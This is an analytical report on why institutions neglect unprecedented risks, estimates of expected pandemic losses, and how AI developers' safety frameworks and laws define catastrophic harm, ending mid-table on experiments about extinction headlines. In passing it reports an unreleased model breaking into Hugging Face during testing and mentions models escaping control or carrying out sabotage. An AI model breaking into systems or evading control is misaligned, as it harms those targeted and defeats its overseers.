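Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used this research to explain why global warming worried so few people. In her account, people take precautions when they feel worried, and recent personal experience strongly influences how they judge a risk. In 2006 most people had experienced little that they would attribute to climate change, and statistics alone could not make them worry. If Weber is right, dread can sometimes correct neglect, and an official who calms the public about a real danger may also remove the pressure to prevent it.

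People may also become less sensitive to each death as the numbers grow. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. People seem to have judged partly by the share of victims saved, which would put programs against the largest disasters at a disadvantage.

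The question was hypothetical, and some respondents may have thought that an institute that saved only 9,000 of 290,000 people must be badly run. A related and more famous result has weaker support. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave about twice as much to a named hungry girl in Mali as to a cause described with statistics about millions of hungry people. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no clear difference.

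The law professor Jonathan Wiener thinks the public worries more than experts do about vivid risks it has experienced, but less than they do about rare catastrophes. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) contrasts such catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies can learn from one ruined fishery how to protect the next, but they may not be able to learn from a catastrophe that destroys them the first time it happens.

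Wiener argues that this inability to learn justifies precaution better than uncertainty does. Officials are uncertain about nearly every new product, but they can usually allow it on a small scale, watch for harm and change the rules. His argument therefore supports early action against only a few risks. He also warns that careless precautions can misdirect effort or create other catastrophic risks.

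It is hard to test whether the public neglects catastrophes that have never happened. Experts who worry about them more than the public does may be right, but they don't have a record of successful predictions about such events. Neglect is easier to demonstrate when a hazard has occurred often enough for researchers to estimate its expected loss.

### Expected losses from pandemics

In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) estimated the expected loss from pandemic influenza using a method that insurers use for floods. They estimated the yearly probability that a pandemic would exceed each level of severity, then added up the losses across all levels. Their evidence included the death rates of six pandemics since the 1700s and an insurance industry estimate that an outbreak on the scale of 1918 has a 0.5% to 1% chance of occurring each year.

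The result was about 720,000 expected deaths a year, roughly three-fifths as many as road crashes cause, although in most years the actual number would be close to zero. Severe pandemics account for about 95% of the expected deaths. Fan and colleagues put the expected toll at 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people a year from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones.

Fan and colleagues valued the total loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of the world's income. Earlier studies, which mostly counted only lost income, implied about $80 billion. The remaining $420 billion is the value placed on the deaths themselves, about $580,000 each. This is far below the $7.9 million that Jarvis and colleagues used for Germany, because Fan and colleagues gave lower values to deaths in poorer countries. Only 28,000 of the expected deaths are in high-income countries, so the governments with the most money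 to spend on prevention would protect relatively few of their own citizens.

The probabilities are much less certain than the arithmetic. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) examined 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, before modern vaccines and treatments became common. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, then combined the distribution of intensities with the number of epidemics that had begun in recent years.

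*Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) more than doubled the estimated time between severe epidemics. The figures for an uncontrolled epidemic are based on the assumption that Covid-19 would have killed eight times as many people without controls.

| At least as intense as | Average interval, as first published | Average interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|
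| Covid-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| Covid-19 without controls | 209 years | 523 years |
| The 1918 influenza | 400 years | 879 years |

The original paper gave a 38% chance of living through an epidemic as intense as an uncontrolled Covid-19 in a 100-year lifetime, but the corrected chance is 17%. For an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 actually was, an interval of 129 years implies a chance of about 54% (1 − (128/129)^100). If new diseases emerge three times as often, which Marani and colleagues consider possible within decades, the interval for an epidemic like the one in 1918 falls to 292 years.

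An average interval of 879 years means a yearly chance of about 0.11%, between a quarter and a ninth of the probability Fan and colleagues used for a pandemic on the scale of 1918. If all severe pandemics were that much rarer, the expected toll would fall from 720,000 deaths a year to between about 115,000 and 190,000. This adjustment is rough because the two studies measure severity differently, but it shows that a reasonable disagreement about one probability can change the estimate greatly.

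### Spending before and after Covid-19

Governments can use a break-even calculation here too. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would require another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. If pandemics cause an expected loss of $500 billion a year, this spending would break even by reducing that loss by 2.1%. If the expected loss is only $80 billion to $130 billion a year, in proportion to the lower death tolls, the spending would have to reduce it by 8% to 13%.

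Those targets look modest, but it's unclear how much safer the money would make people. In 2019 a widely cited index ranked the United States first in the world for epidemic preparedness, yet the country later had one of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich nations. Spending on stockpiles and laboratories doesn't ensure that leaders will use them well.

Even so, actual spending was far below these sums. According to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, donors gave about $374 million for pandemic preparedness in 2019, less than 1% of all health aid. After Covid-19, governments set up the Pandemic Fund to help poorer countries prepare. It awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, compared with an estimated shortfall of $10.5 billion each year. The institute also estimated that total health aid, which supports many of the same clinics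 and laboratories, fell by 21% in 2025.

In 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators and killed five people, Congress gave about $940 million to the main federal grant program for state and local health emergency preparedness. By 2020 the yearly amount had fallen to $675 million. Covid-19 then killed more than a million Americans, but by 2023 the amount had risen only to $735 million. After inflation, that was less than half the 2002 level and also below the 2020 level.

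Congress spent trillions of dollars on the response to COVID-19 and the economic damage it caused, but did not provide the $88 billion over five years that the White House requested in 2022 to prepare for future pandemics. In August 2025 the government also canceled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. The health secretary said the vaccines were ineffective against respiratory infections, a claim that many scientists rejected. That decision came from a dispute about vaccines, so fading memories of the pandemic can't fully explain low spending on preparedness.

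### Attention that rises and fades

The experiments and much of this history suggest that attention to a hazard rises after a vivid disaster and then fades, even when the risk hasn't changed. If so, institutions would tend to give too much weight to recent catastrophes and too little to unprecedented ones. Researchers can test this by comparing spending over time with estimates of the risk made before the disaster.

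Flood insurance provides a fairly clean test. The economist Justin Gallagher reported in 2014 that the number of policies in American communities rose by up to 9% after a flood and returned to its earlier level within about nine years. Some of the decline may have come from people moving away, but years without a flood don't justify it on their own. As with Hazard B, a short record without a disaster is weak evidence about the danger. Even where the yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 50, nine years without one are 83% likely.

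A homeowner who buys flood insurance after a flood and drops it nine years later has probably made a mistake, but the timing doesn't show which decision was wrong. The insurance may have been worth buying all along, or it may never have been worth its price. The same is true of a government that doubles its disaster budget and later cuts it. Judging whether the peak was too high or the later level too low requires an estimate of the risk and of what the money would prevent.

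Successful prevention can also make governments complacent about chronic harms, much as a long run of luck can make them complacent about catastrophes. Fan and colleagues suggest that as malaria becomes rarer, it loses political visibility, and some governments may then cut control programs too early. Malaria can return after such cuts.

Several cases don't fit the pattern. Covid-19 was recent, vivid and very deadly, yet it did not produce a lasting increase in the American preparedness grants. Counterterrorism budgets, by contrast, were still high fifteen years after September 11. One possible reason is that the attacks led the government to create permanent agencies with staff, contractors and supporters in Congress, which can keep budgets high after the fear has faded.

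People also sometimes fear disasters that have never happened. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest hazard even before Three Mile Island. Hiroshima may already have given them a vivid picture of what radiation could do. A frightening image can apparently take the place of direct experience, so unprecedented risks aren't always neglected.

Institutions can act against a new danger even when it arouses little dread. In the 1990s, American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion to repair software that might fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Nobody had lived through such a failure, but programmers could find the faulty code and knew the deadline for fixing it. Companies also had good reason to pay, since the failures would have shut down their own operations. Preparing for pandemics is harder because nobody knows when the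 next one will start, and a country that pays to stop an outbreak early gets only a small share of the benefit.

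## What AI safety frameworks count as catastrophic and what they leave out

Companies that build the most capable AI models are trying to prepare for catastrophes that nobody has experienced, which institutions may be prone to neglect. They can't prepare for everything, so each company needs a rule for which harms are bad enough to include in its frontier safety framework. Many rules use a severity threshold, a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, which leaves out smaller harms. Other wording can leave out gradual harms of any size. This difference matters when judging whether a framework neglects chronic harm.

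### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit definition of severe harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decides which AI capabilities could lead to harm on that scale, then sets the levels at which a model needs safeguards. A model at the "High" level must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before OpenAI can release it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

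The frameworks' rules apply before anyone is hurt. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if the risk meets all five of these criteria.

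| Criterion | What it requires | Effect on chronic harms |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Small, though diffuse causes are harder to trace |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | Excludes harms that depend mainly on how people use a model |
| Severe | A plausible way to reach the severity threshold | Excludes harms by size |
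| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | Excludes old harms that AI does little to worsen |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Excludes harms by form |

The third criterion concerns only size. OpenAI does not require the deaths to come from one event or within a set period, so Hazard A, which kills 1,000 people a year one at a time, would reach "thousands" within a few years.

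The financial threshold is much harder to reach than the one for deaths. At $10 million per life, for example, $200 billion of damage is equivalent to 20,000 deaths, but a harm that kills people can qualify with about 2,000. Because the thresholds measure only deaths, injuries and financial losses, damage to elections or public trust counts only if it eventually causes one of these.

The fifth criterion excludes harms based on how they unfold. Coal pollution would probably fail it despite its large death toll, because the deaths come gradually and power companies can prevent most future ones by installing scrubbers or closing plants.

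A gradual harm can still qualify as catastrophic if nobody could remedy it. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, partly because it considers the risk "potentially irremediable". An accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms interact and weaken a society, might qualify for the same reason. But those who want to include it would have to show in advance that nobody could stop or repair the damage, which is difficult when each smaller harm looks manageable.

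The measurability criterion also tends to exclude chronic harms, though less directly. A company can test whether a model writes convincing scam messages, but no laboratory test can show how many criminals will send them or how many banks will block the payments. The criterion excludes some dread risks too. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories", which need more study, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

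The requirement that a harm be net new can include old kinds of harm. Fraud is ancient, but fraud that one person can commit against a million people for a few dollars would be new in scale and cost. It makes sense to focus on what AI adds to a problem, much as an agency should consider what its next dollar would prevent. But a small addition to a very common harm can still hurt many people.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

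OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included persuasion among its four tracked categories. A model would reach the High level if its content was as persuasive as that of someone able to change opinion across a country. It would reach the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

The company gave two reasons. It said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria for inclusion. It did not say which criteria they fail.

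OpenAI is unlikely to have left persuasion out because it considered the harm implausible, since it already investigates people who use its products for influence operations. Difficulty of measurement isn't a convincing reason either. OpenAI had been testing its models for persuasion, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as a borderline medium risk. Those tests may have been poor guides to what happens in a real election, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

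The more likely obstacles are severity and the fifth criterion. A propaganda campaign that changes the result of an election might not kill anyone or cause obvious financial losses, and its effects build up over many conversations rather than instantly. But a country can rarely rerun an election after the winner has taken office, so some persuasion risks could count as irremediable. Whether persuasion meets the criteria depends on the outcome, and OpenAI rejected the whole category without discussing particular outcomes.

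OpenAI tracks some risks that need a response from society, so that need can't be enough to exclude a risk. Its plan for the most dangerous biological capabilities includes contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness, and its plan for cyberattacks includes better policies for defense. In both cases, OpenAI treats action by society as an addition to its own safeguards.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that OpenAI's other teams and society at large should handle moderate persuasion risks, but argues that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level of persuasion. It adds that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

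This seems right about extreme persuasion. OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category, a list it created for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. That would have committed the company to developing better tests without forcing it to delay any release. Leaving persuasion off both lists requires more confidence that it can't lead to severe harm, and OpenAI published no evidence for that.

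The case for removal is stronger for ordinary influence operations. An operator may run thousands of fake accounts whose messages look harmless individually. The pattern appears only after the model is released, so monitoring accounts may catch more of it than testing the model beforehand.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the category: the company's Model Spec (a document that sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

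These measures affect how models behave and what customers may do with them. The old category was instead meant to identify a level of persuasive ability that called for stronger safeguards before release. The Model Spec is also partly aspirational. OpenAI reorganized it in October 2026, and one of its aims is now for models to help users make their own decisions. But the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

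OpenAI may change its criteria again. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the decision followed Astra's cybersecurity results and an incident in which an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI apparently had not published the rewrite by early November, since its *Safety* news page listed no new framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9. Both events behind the rewrite involved cyberattacks, so they give little reason to expect that persuasion will return to the framework.

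### How other developers define catastrophe

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its criteria came partly from Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published two months earlier. Meta required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", which it quantified, and made measurability a separate criterion. Meta had a similar requirement under plausibility, where it had to be able to simulate the threat.

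Meta used its criteria, including the requirement for a sudden or irremediable harm, to select cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which fit the wording well. OpenAI then applied almost the same wording to a broader set of risks, so the requirement did not begin as a response to persuasion.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "catastrophic risk" to refer generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its plain meaning, with no numerical threshold, and Anthropic deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

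That wording excludes harms by size but not by form. Smaller harms that gradually destabilized the world's financial system would seem to qualify. But Anthropic's recommendations for the industry name only four capability thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- the expertise to create new weapons of those kinds
- AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings
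- the automation of research in important fields, beginning with AI itself

None of the four covers fraud, persuasion or any other harm that occurs mainly in small amounts. The threshold for new weapons applies to weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19, which killed about 15 million people. That is more than a thousand times the minimum number of deaths in OpenAI's definition.

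A definition without numbers, such as Anthropic's, is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check. Someone who thinks OpenAI has wrongly excluded a harm can compare an estimate of the damage with the published threshold, but with Anthropic they have to argue about what counts as fundamental destabilization. Anthropic partly compensates by promising to publish its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess in its Risk Reports, which it issues every three to six months.

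Google DeepMind treats persuasion very differently from OpenAI. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The change can happen over many interactions, but the additional expected harm must be severe in scale.

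Google DeepMind's framework refers to expected harm and repeated interactions, so it can cover damage that builds up. It doesn't give a number for "severe", so two analysts could disagree about whether a model meets the threshold. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The two companies face similar technical problems, so the difficulty of testing can't by itself explain their different decisions.

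### Definitions in law

Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds than OpenAI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes, including murder, assault, extortion and theft.

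The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and to report serious safety incidents. A harm outside the definition may still be illegal, but this part of the law doesn't require developers to describe a plan for it.

OpenAI complies with the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI through a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. For harm to people, it mentions only deaths, while the California law also counts serious injuries.

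OpenAI therefore works with two definitions of a very serious harm, one set by law and one in its own Preparedness Framework. The legal threshold is at least 40 times lower for deaths and at least 200 times lower for financial losses, but it applies only to single incidents, a limit the framework does not have. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

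The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Later amendments brought the law close to California's by lowering the threshold to 50 people and requiring a single incident. The single-incident requirement made the law more lenient about losses that accumulate, even though the lower threshold made it stricter about sudden deaths.

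The EU's rules set no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. The AI Act defines a systemic risk partly by its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and by whether it can spread at scale. The risk must also arise from the advanced capabilities of the most powerful models. The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, lists speed and difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk systemic. OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, require a risk to have at least one of two similar features.

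The code also requires signatories to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. That explains why the subject appears in OpenAI's legal document a year after the company removed persuasion from its own framework. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for harmful manipulation, so it hasn't yet said how manipulative a model would have to be to need stronger safeguards. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

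### Ten million small frauds

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that criminals use frontier AI models to write messages, imitate relatives' voices and hold long conversations with their targets. Over a year, ten million people each lose $500. The total is:

10,000,000 × $500 = $5 billion

About 27,000 people lose money each day, but no day stands out, and no single incident exists.

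The fraud is too small to meet OpenAI's severity test. To reach $200 billion, the criminals would have to take $500 each from 400 million victims, or $20,000 from each of the ten million. Even then, the fraud would probably fail the fifth criterion, because the losses would come gradually and banks could block payments and refund many of the victims.

California's law produces the same result for different reasons. The losses are five times the law's threshold, but they don't come from a single incident. The criminals' involvement is also an obstacle, because the law counts only crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

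If AI agents carried out the fraud entirely on their own, human oversight would no longer exclude it, and it would count as theft because the law's definition of theft includes taking property by false pretenses. A year of separate frauds would still not count as catastrophic. But if the agents broke into a payment company and took $500 from each of the same ten million people in one night, the theft would qualify. The victims and losses are the same in both cases, and only the timing and number of incidents differ.

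A court might decide that a year-long campaign by one group was a single incident, but the campaign would count as catastrophic only if that group took more than $1 billion. If 50 groups each took $100 million, none of their campaigns would count, even though the total was $5 billion. Applying an exponent to the number of deaths also requires deciding what counts as one event.

| Test | Does the fraud count? | Main reason |
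|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | $5 billion is too small, and banks could remedy much of the harm |
| Meta's framework | Almost certainly not | The losses are neither catastrophic nor irremediable |
| Anthropic's policy | No | The losses would not destabilize global systems |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Unclear | It covers manipulation but sets no figure for severe harm |
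| California's SB 53 | No | There is no single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes, if AI acted without meaningful human intervention | The losses can be added up |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | There is no single incident |
| EU code of practice | Possibly | There is no minimum loss, but the risk must come from advanced capabilities |

Most of the developers would exclude the fraud at least partly because of its size, whereas California and the amended New York law exclude it because of its form, however large it becomes. To include such cases, OpenAI would have to change both its threshold and its fifth criterion. California could cover the version in which AI agents act alone by removing the words "single incident".

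A model that contributed to 1,000 separate deaths a year would not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, because no single incident would kill more than 50 people.

### The reasons for a high bar

The definitions may still be right. A company might sensibly use different procedures for irreversible harms, such as deaths from an engineered epidemic, than for a $500 loss that a bank can refund. Whether the drafters are justified in leaving out a harm depends on the kind of reasons they have.

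OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". That reason justifies leaving out a harm only if the harm is smaller, so it doesn't support the fifth criterion. A chronic harm that costs $300 billion is larger than a sudden one that costs $200 billion, so it should get more attention if attention is proportional to magnitude.

A severity threshold like OpenAI's doesn't measure expected loss, because it ignores probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths would meet the threshold, although its expected loss is half a death, while a harm certain to kill 500 people would not. OpenAI can fairly answer that nobody knows the probability of most AI catastrophes, so it has to sort risks by how bad they could be. That is a reason to use the threshold as a first filter, but not to assume that everything below it matters less.

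Measurability concerns which risks a company can catch by testing a model before release, and someone has to look for the other harms afterwards. OpenAI proposes monitoring for manipulation, which is reasonable if the monitoring works. With fraud, however, each developer sees only what criminals do with its own models, while banks and the police see the losses. Unless they share what they know, none of them may be able to tell how much AI has added to those losses.

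The suddenness requirement could also reflect a division of labor, though OpenAI doesn't make that argument. Slow harms give people time to notice and respond. Wiener similarly argues that officials can usually learn from a harm unless it destroys them the first time. But time helps only if someone is watching and has the power to act. Pollution from American coal plants was killing tens of thousands of people a year long before most of the plants had scrubbers.

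The most common reason for leaving out lesser harms is that other policies deal with them. OpenAI says its safety work covers many risks below the threshold. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects so that its Responsible Scaling Policy can focus on the risks the company considers most serious. If a company treated every complaint about its chatbot as a possible catastrophe, it would probably handle both complaints and catastrophic risks badly.

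This reason depends on whether the other policies work. Anthropic's Usage Policy is substantive. The company revised it in late 2026, and according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the changes clarified its rules on deceptive activity and required a human with the authority to change Claude's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses. But someone who wants to commit fraud will ignore those rules, so their value depends on how often Anthropic catches people who break them.

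The catastrophic risks also get more formal scrutiny. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has to publish regular assessments of those risks, explain whether the benefits justify them, and report on its safeguards. The policy has no similar requirement for the harms it leaves to other teams. Those teams may still do excellent work, but outsiders have less information to judge it by.

Lawmakers can cover different harms in different statutes. Fraud was illegal long before AI, and California passed a separate law on companion chatbots in the same year as SB 53. But fraud laws mainly punish the person who commits the fraud. SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, while a fraud law doesn't necessarily require the developer of a widely used model to publish one for reducing fraud losses.

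There is also a practical case for the words "single incident". Without them, almost any widely used product could exceed $1 billion in losses within a few years. Telephone and email fraud, for example, causes enormous losses every year. If lawmakers added up every loss to which a model had contributed, the threshold might soon cover every popular model and no longer help regulators identify the unusually dangerous ones.

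They could avoid this by counting only the losses that would not have happened without the model. If criminals would have taken $4.5 billion of the $5 billion anyway, AI added $500 million, which is below California's threshold even if the losses did not have to come from a single incident. If they would have taken only $1 billion, AI added $4 billion, well above the threshold. Someone would have to make that estimate from crime reports and bank records, because testing the model before release could not provide it.

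## Whether fear drives AI priorities and crowds out other harms

Most frontier safety frameworks leave out the small, frequent harms that AI can do. Critics often explain this by claiming that people prioritize AI catastrophes because they dread them, and that this takes attention away from people AI is already harming. These claims need different evidence, because the first is about a cause and the second about an effect. A government might fund catastrophe research out of fear without cutting anything else, or close its office on algorithmic bias for reasons other than fear.

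### How much people dread AI

The rating scales that psychologists first used for nuclear power now cover AI as well. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine scales such as dread, newness and control. A combination of scales that mainly reflects dread and fatality correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Some ratings of how new or unknown a risk is were linked to this combination at least as closely as to a second combination. Dread and unknown risk therefore separated less neatly than in older surveys, which makes it harder to tell whether people fear a new technology or just find it unfamiliar.

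Other researchers who borrow this method for AI often measure something other than gut fear. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* treats dread as roughly the importance of a task's possible consequences, which a person can rate highly without feeling afraid. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* measures how subjective a task is and how risky errors would be.

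Feeling a lack of control, which is part of the dread factor, isn't specific to catastrophes either. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* connects it to students' career worries.

People who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about the others too. The research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 people about 16 concerns and found that every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried group, labeled "Extreme Alarm", made up 29% of the sample. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local road dangers such as speeding and drunk driving.

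In these surveys, people who worry more about a new technology also tend to worry more about everyday harms. We might expect the opposite if fear of the technology displaced concern about those harms. But some people worry about everything, and they would produce these correlations even if each new fear took a little attention from the others. The surveys also don't show how people would spend a limited budget.

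### What the public and experts worry about

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups agreed fairly well about AI in medical diagnosis and crime, but not about letting AI decide court cases or make political decisions.

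This resembles the old contrast between calm experts and an alarmed public, but an average over such varied scenarios is weak evidence about catastrophes. The experts were also academics, who may differ from AI company staff.

Surveys about particular harms show that both the public and AI experts worry a great deal about ordinary ones. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults were very or extremely concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts. Similar shares of adults (66%) and experts (70%) were this concerned about inaccurate information.

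Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and 86% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median researcher also gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Someone who takes that figure literally could put catastrophes first without being driven by dread. If the outcome were extinction within a century, a 5% chance would mean more than three times as many expected deaths as on the world's roads over the same period. The 5% is only a guess about something nobody has observed, but relying on a bad guess is a different mistake from setting priorities out of fear.

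Public fear is therefore a poor explanation for an agenda that puts catastrophes first. If politicians and companies simply followed it, they would probably start with jobs and false information.

### The people who write the frameworks

The people who wrote the frameworks might still dread catastrophes more than the public does. None of these surveys measured their dread, so the claim that dread biases these writers rests on analogy with other people and other hazards.

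Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, describe how biases could affect developers and policymakers. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger of AI, and repeated headlines about extinction can make it seem more plausible regardless of the evidence. Repeated advertisements that a product is safe can have the opposite effect. People may also underestimate the chance of extinction because nobody can remember one. A team that concentrates on a product's most obvious harms may set goals too narrow to cover the others.

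Roy-Stang and Davies reviewed earlier research and chose the biases they considered relevant, but did not test anyone who works on AI. Their review gives reasons to expect errors in both directions, but no way to tell which are larger.

A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. This is a good reason to check the risk estimates, though vivid dangers can also be large.

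What the frameworks cover is weak evidence against dread as the main explanation. Nuclear weapons are almost certainly at least as frightening as nuclear power, yet OpenAI doesn't track them. It does track AI self-improvement, which is much harder to picture. But it also tracks biological weapons, which are frightening and plausibly very dangerous.

To test this properly, researchers would ask framework authors to rate many AI harms for dread and to estimate the probability and size of each. If framework authors included the more dreaded harms even when they estimated the expected loss to be no higher than for other harms, dread would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to allow for legitimate reasons to include a harm, such as how well a company can test for it.

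### The distraction argument

The claim that concern about AI catastrophes distracts from present harms became prominent in 2023. In May, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, the editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

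Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had made a similar argument two weeks before the statement, in a comment for the Oxford Internet Institute. They wrote that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects today. One of their examples was water use, which they put at 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized data center.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the people who signed the statement believe current AI systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers. If they don't believe this, the threat is less pressing than a pandemic or a war already under way.

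A danger that is ten years away may still require work now if the safeguards take ten years to develop, just as a city can't wait for a storm warning to start building a sea wall. But supporters of early work have to explain why it can't wait.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee did not rule out catastrophes but considered them less likely.

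Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. *Nature and the machines*, an earlier reply to the editorial, argues that the journal failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. Both replies give good reasons to work on catastrophes, but they don't answer the charge of distraction, because a minister might accept that both kinds of risk matter and still not have time to address both.

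A stronger reply is that the distraction may not have happened. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests separately whether talk of existential risk has turned politicians toward the future and whether such a focus would take attention from current harms. It concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, partly because a 2023 analysis by Grunewald found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms. However, interest in all aspects of AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT, so attention to bias or fraud could have risen and still have been lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

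### What headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that made that comparison directly by showing some people stories about extinction and others none. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms and the third's about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

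Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, in points on each scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
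|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
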